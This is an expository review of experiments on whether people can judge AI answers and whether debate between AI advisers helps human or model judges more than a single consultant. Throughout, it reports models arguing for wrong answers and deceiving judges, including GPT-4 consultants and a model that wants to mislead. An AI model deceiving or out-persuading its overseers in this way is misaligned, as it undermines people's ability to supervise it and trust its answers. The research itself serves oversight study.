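### The wording and length of explanations

A participant reading a model's answer has to judge its reliability largely from the text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people can do this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They recruited 301 people in the US through Prolific, gave each of them 40 questions with a model's answers, and asked for the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered MMLU questions, a setup similar to the sandwiching experiments. GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, answered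 trivia questions.

The researchers compared these ratings with the model's own confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities it gave to possible answers. Chatbot users don't normally see these probabilities. The researchers used a statistic called AUC to measure how well each kind of rating separated right answers from wrong ones. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless rating scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

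| | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, MMLU | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, MMLU | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

People could barely tell right answers from wrong ones by reading the models' ordinary explanations, and on MMLU they generally overestimated the models' accuracy. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were no better at judging the answers.

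In a further experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models' explanations open with "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure" wording, and varied the explanations' length. People trusted answers more when the wording was more confident. They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare statement of the answer and confidence level. The extra text did not help them judge accuracy. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

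This may help explain how detailed replies misled participants in 2022. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may encourage such replies, because people prefer longer, more detailed explanations. They also suggest that a model may produce text that justifies an answer it has already given.

The researchers then estimated what would happen if a model's wording matched its confidence. They kept only people's ratings of answers where the two happened to agree, with "not sure" paired with low confidence and "sure" with high confidence. These ratings were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

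Knowing that an answer was doubtful did not help participants choose the right alternative, and their own answers to the MMLU questions did not become more accurate. Across both experiments, they agreed with the model's answer 82% of the time. They scored 51% with GPT-3.5, which was right 52% of the time, and 45% with PaLM 2, which was right 47% of the time. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

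A developer who only wants to find doubtful answers might therefore do better using the model's own probabilities than people's confidence in what it writes. But those probabilities can be unreliable too. The 2022 model's calibration error was 6 points on MMLU and 7 on QuALITY in the zero-shot test, but 16 and 17 when it wrote out its reasoning before answering.

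## Whether arguments for both sides help on reading tasks

The QuALITY participants in 2022 could check the assistant's quotations, but someone with only one adviser may never see the evidence against that adviser's answer. Debate gives the judge an argument for each answer. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems. They reasoned that an equally capable opponent would expose false claims, which should make honesty the better strategy. Several groups have since tested debate on QuALITY questions, which helps show whether the gain on reading tasks depends on the form of help.

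### Written arguments in 2022

The first of these tests came seven months before the chat experiment. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 freelance writers to read QuALITY passages and argue for one of two answers. Each argument could be up to 500 characters and came with one to three quotations from the passage. Half the arguments defended a wrong answer. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose the answer they defended, so those defending a wrong answer had a reason to mislead.

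One question is about what showed that Si, a retired space pilot, was humble. The correct answer is that he did not realise he would be a celebrity in a fashionable bar, and the wrong answer is that he behaved quaintly at a banquet where he received a gold watch. The writers arguing for each answer both used genuine quotations.

The judges were 194 crowd workers who had 90 seconds with each passage and learned the correct answer afterwards. They saw either the passage alone, the passage with the writers' quotations, or the passage with both the quotations and the arguments. They were least accurate with the passage alone and most accurate with the passage and quotations. Adding the arguments did not help further. In a later survey of 91 judges, those who reported reading the quotations had been more accurate than those who did not, but reading the arguments made no significant difference.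 A quarter of the judges mistrusted the arguments.

Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments had failed because the writers worked separately, so neither side pointed out the other's mistakes. To test this, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used new writers to rebut the existing arguments, again with quotations. In one story, an alien ship is carrying human captives, and the question is whether its main concern is to deliver them unharmed to its masters or to bounty hunters. The argument for the bounty hunters was that they typically want their captives unharmed. The rebuttal was that the story never mentions bounty hunters.

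This time the judges were the 16 best performers from a trial with 32 freelancers. They had up to five minutes for each judgement and could decline to answer. The researchers later changed the scoring so that judges did better to decline unless they were at least 75% sure, up from 60%. These are the results after the rebuttals:

| | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations only, answer if 60% sure | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
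| Quotations and arguments, answer if 60% sure | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| Quotations only, answer if 75% sure | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Quotations and arguments, answer if 75% sure | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

The arguments made no significant difference under either rule, though a study with only 16 judges could have missed a small benefit or harm. Poor writing is unlikely to explain the result, because the researchers rated a sample of the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average, and rated those for correct answers higher than those for wrong ones.

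### How chatting could help when arguments did not

These results are compatible with the QuALITY participants' success in the chat experiment, partly because the comparisons were different. Bowman and colleagues compared people who had an assistant with people who had to search the story alone. In the second Parrish experiment, even the judges without arguments had quotations already picked out for both answers. Quotations had helped in the first Parrish experiment, and asking for them was one of the main strategies in the chat experiment. Both sets of results would make sense if people benefit from finding the relevant passages but gain little from reading an argument about them.

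Chat participants could also follow up on their doubts, for example by asking for another quotation. Judges of written arguments were given only the evidence the writers had selected, although they could look through the passage for more.

The advice was also less reliable in the written debates, because one of the two arguments always defended a wrong answer. The model behind the 2022 assistant was more accurate on QuALITY than unaided participants, so people could have improved their scores just by agreeing with it. A debate judge can't do the same because the two arguments conflict, and choosing a side at random gives 50% on a two-option question. This difference could explain why chat participants gained more over their unaided scores, but not why they also scored higher than the model.

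### Debates between people

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, let the two sides answer each other and the judge over several rounds. Their 19 participants, most of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. The debaters could read the story. The judges could not, but the software marked genuine quotations so that they knew which ones to trust. In consultancy, a single adviser argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. The researchers also ran both formats with GPT-4 in place of the human advisers:

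| | Sessions | Judges' accuracy | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 154 | 84% | 2.7 |
| Consultancy with a person | 96 | 74% | 4.0 |
| Debate between GPT-4 debaters | 87 | 78% | 3.8 |
| Consultancy with GPT-4 | 76 | 80% | 4.2 |

With human advisers, judges were 10 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy (p = 0.04). The p-value calculation treats the sessions as independent, although many shared a story or a judge. The researchers also added consultancy several months after they began collecting debates, and the group of debaters changed over that time. The result is therefore fairly weak evidence for debate. With GPT-4 as the adviser, judges' accuracy did not clearly differ between debate and consultancy.

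Human consultants were good at defending wrong answers and deceived the judge 40% of the time. GPT-4 was much worse at it, and judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer but only 74% when it defended the right one. Judges may have been able to tell that GPT-4 was lying because it lied badly, whereas an honest consultant could never remove all their doubt.

In 52% of the mistakes in human consultancy, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. An opponent in a debate might help by supplying that evidence, but in 46% of the mistakes in human debate, the honest debater had overlooked something important.

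Judges were also sometimes confidently wrong. Their score for each session was:

score = log₂(p) − 0.05 × t

Here p is the probability the judge assigned to the correct answer, and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who said 50% and stopped immediately would score −1. Judges would lose only 0.07 points for assigning 95% to the correct answer, but 4.3 for assigning it 5%. They averaged −0.89 in human debates and between −1.16 and −1.24 in the other three conditions, where they would have scored higher by saying 50% and stopping immediately.

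Michael and colleagues did not test quotations without arguments, so the experiment can't show whether the debaters' reasoning helped or they were just good at finding evidence.

### Debates between more persuasive models

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) did find an advantage for debates between models. The debaters were copies of GPT-4-Turbo, a later version of GPT-4. For each turn, the model wrote 16 arguments and then selected the most persuasive. The 21 human judges could not read the story but could see which quotations were genuine. They gave 953 judgements on 47 two-option questions and were right 88% of the time after debate and 78% after consultancy. People with no help scored 60% on a separate set of 24 questions.

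The same judges were equally accurate in debates where they could question the debaters between rounds and in debates where they could only read a finished transcript. This makes it less likely that the written arguments of 2022 failed because judges couldn't ask questions. Questioning may matter more when there is only one adviser, as in the chat experiment. Additional rounds made language model judges more accurate in consultancy but not in debate.

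Khan and colleagues also tested the arguments and quotations separately, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. It was most accurate with quotations alone, less accurate with both, and least accurate with arguments alone. This agrees with Parrish and colleagues' results with people. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. Much of the gain from 60% to 88% may therefore have come from the evidence the debaters found.

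The researchers varied how persuasive the debaters and consultants were by changing the model and the number of arguments it could choose from. Model judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. A more persuasive consultant is also better at defending wrong answers, and it has no opponent to challenge it.

The evidence from human judges is more limited. In 519 further judgements, they were less accurate when the debaters were Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5, which model judges had found less persuasive than GPT-4-Turbo. Their accuracy was about the same with either debater, although model judges had found Claude 2.1 much more persuasive than GPT-3.5. The questions also differed from those in the main test.

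Michael told Quanta Magazine that the models had become good enough at debating for results to start appearing. Better debating may be part of the explanation, but debate still beat consultancy in Khan and colleagues' first trial with people, which used GPT-4 without selecting its most persuasive arguments. Their prompts, format or judges may also have mattered.

Debate did not clearly make the judges more accurate than the model alone. GPT-4-Turbo was right 92.5% of the time when it read the story and answered by itself, 4.5 points above the human judges' average after debate. Combining up to six judges' confidence-weighted answers raised their accuracy to between 95% and 98%, but 47 questions are too few to establish such a small lead over the model. Khan and colleagues treated the model's score with the story as an upper limit, because they had hidden the story from the judges to make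 them non-experts. Their experiment shows that people can recover most of the information available to two opposed advisers. A developer with the same model and story could have got similarly accurate answers without the judges.

### The objection to random consultants

Debate's 10-point lead in both experiments depends on a consultant who defends the wrong answer half the time. A deployed model is usually right about questions like these, so its users would receive much better advice. The effect on a judge's accuracy is:

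judge's accuracy = M × a + (1 − M) × b

In standard consultancy, the consultant defends the right answer on half the questions. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges with human consultants were right 74% of the time overall and 60% of the time when the consultant defended a wrong answer, which implies about 88% when the consultant defended the right one. If the consultant had been right 90% of the time and the judges had reacted in the same way, they would have scored about 85%, slightly more than the 84% they achieved with debate but less than the 90% they would have scored by always agreeing with the consultant.

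In *Open consultancy*, Roger (2024) proposed letting the model choose which answer to defend and training it to be as convincing as possible. If true answers are easier to defend than false ones, this training should make even a model that wants to mislead people defend true answers. If they are equally easy to defend, such a model could defend a wrong answer every time, whereas assigning it an answer at random would still give the judge a 50% chance of being right. Roger argued that researchers should check whether debate works better than open consultancy, since debate is more complicated.

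Michael and colleagues had chosen random assignment to represent a worst case, in which human feedback can't distinguish true answers from false ones and so only trains a model to sound truthful. One of the researchers who ran such experiments also defended random assignment in a reply to Roger, arguing that it stops judges from scoring well just by deferring to an accurate model, which makes it easier to measure how much they learn from each format. The researcher agreed that open consultancy was a good baseline but thought it should be compared with a debate in which the model also chooses its answer.

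Random assignment is a reasonable way to test whether people can learn the truth from an adviser they have no reason to trust, but it can't show whether debate would improve on the answers of a model that is usually right.

Kenton and colleagues compared the formats under both arrangements. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the advice, and the same model and three weaker ones served as judges. Each judge answered 128 two-option questions from each of nine datasets, including QuALITY. When the researchers assigned the answers, judges did better with debate than with consultancy on every type of task. On reading tasks, all but the weakest judge also did better with debate than with no help, but every judge did best when it could read the article.

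Gemini was right on 88% of the reading questions when it chose its own answer. In open consultancy, the judges agreed with it about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. After correcting an early error in how they selected the consultant's answers, the researchers reported that weak judges scored roughly what Gemini would have scored alone, as expected if judges mostly agree with it.

In open debate, a second copy of Gemini argued against the chosen answer. Judges caught many more of Gemini's mistakes, but they also rejected more of its right answers, and their overall accuracy on reading tasks was lower than with open consultancy. To improve on a model that is right 88% of the time, judges have to correct its wrong answers at more than seven times the rate at which they reject its right ones. Roger, commenting on the results of Kenton and colleagues, described open consultancy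 as a way to find out what a model believes, not to catch its mistakes.

### Human judges of COVID-19 claims

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on factual claims about COVID-19, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. The 68 human judges came from Prolific, and half held mainstream views about the disease while half were sceptical of them. GPT-4o gave the advice and could cite scientific sources. In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, the model could not cite such sources when it argued for both options, and its arguments did not significantly raise accuracy.

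Judges gave an answer before and after three rounds with the advisers. The last two rows below combine the published results for smaller groups:

| | Sessions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 448 | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Consultancy | 448 | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| – consultant defended the right answer | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| – consultant defended the wrong answer | 230 | 61% | 37% |

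Debate raised judges' accuracy by about 7 points over what they achieved on their own. Consultancy had almost no effect on average, because a consultant who defended the right answer raised accuracy by 22 points and one who defended the wrong answer lowered it by 24.

With these figures, the formula implies that consultancy would have matched debate's 70.1% accuracy if the consultant had been right about 70% of the time and judges had reacted in the same way. With a more reliable consultant, judges would have been more accurate than with debate. The actual threshold may be somewhat higher, because a model that chooses its own answers tends to make mistakes on the hardest questions, where judges are also less likely to notice them. Kenton and colleagues suggested this as the reason their judges did worse with wrong answers the model had chosen than with wrong answers it had been assigned.

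Debate gave judges some protection against bad advice. Judges with mainstream views changed a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies, and their final accuracy was 15 points higher with debate than with consultancy. Among sceptical judges, the difference in accuracy was only about 5 points and could have been due to chance (p = 0.2).

### A critic who can agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) directly compared debate with open consultancy on programming problems and logic puzzles, using language models rather than people as judges. One model proposed a solution and argued for it, and a critic could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. No model had to defend an assigned answer, so the consultancy baseline was not artificially weak.

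Debate raised judges' macro-F1 scores by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge, mostly because judges approved fewer wrong solutions. It made no clear difference in the other two. Macro-F1 averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores low.

In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Elasky and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis, since they had only five pairings. Leaving out the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single critique provided most of the benefit. This fits the earlier result from Saunders and colleagues that people found more faults in summaries when they could read a model's critiques.

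These tasks also give a judge something specific to check. If a critic names an input that makes a program fail, the judge can work through the program with that input. A judge who can't read the story can confirm that a quotation is genuine, but can't tell whether the debaters have left out a passage that matters.
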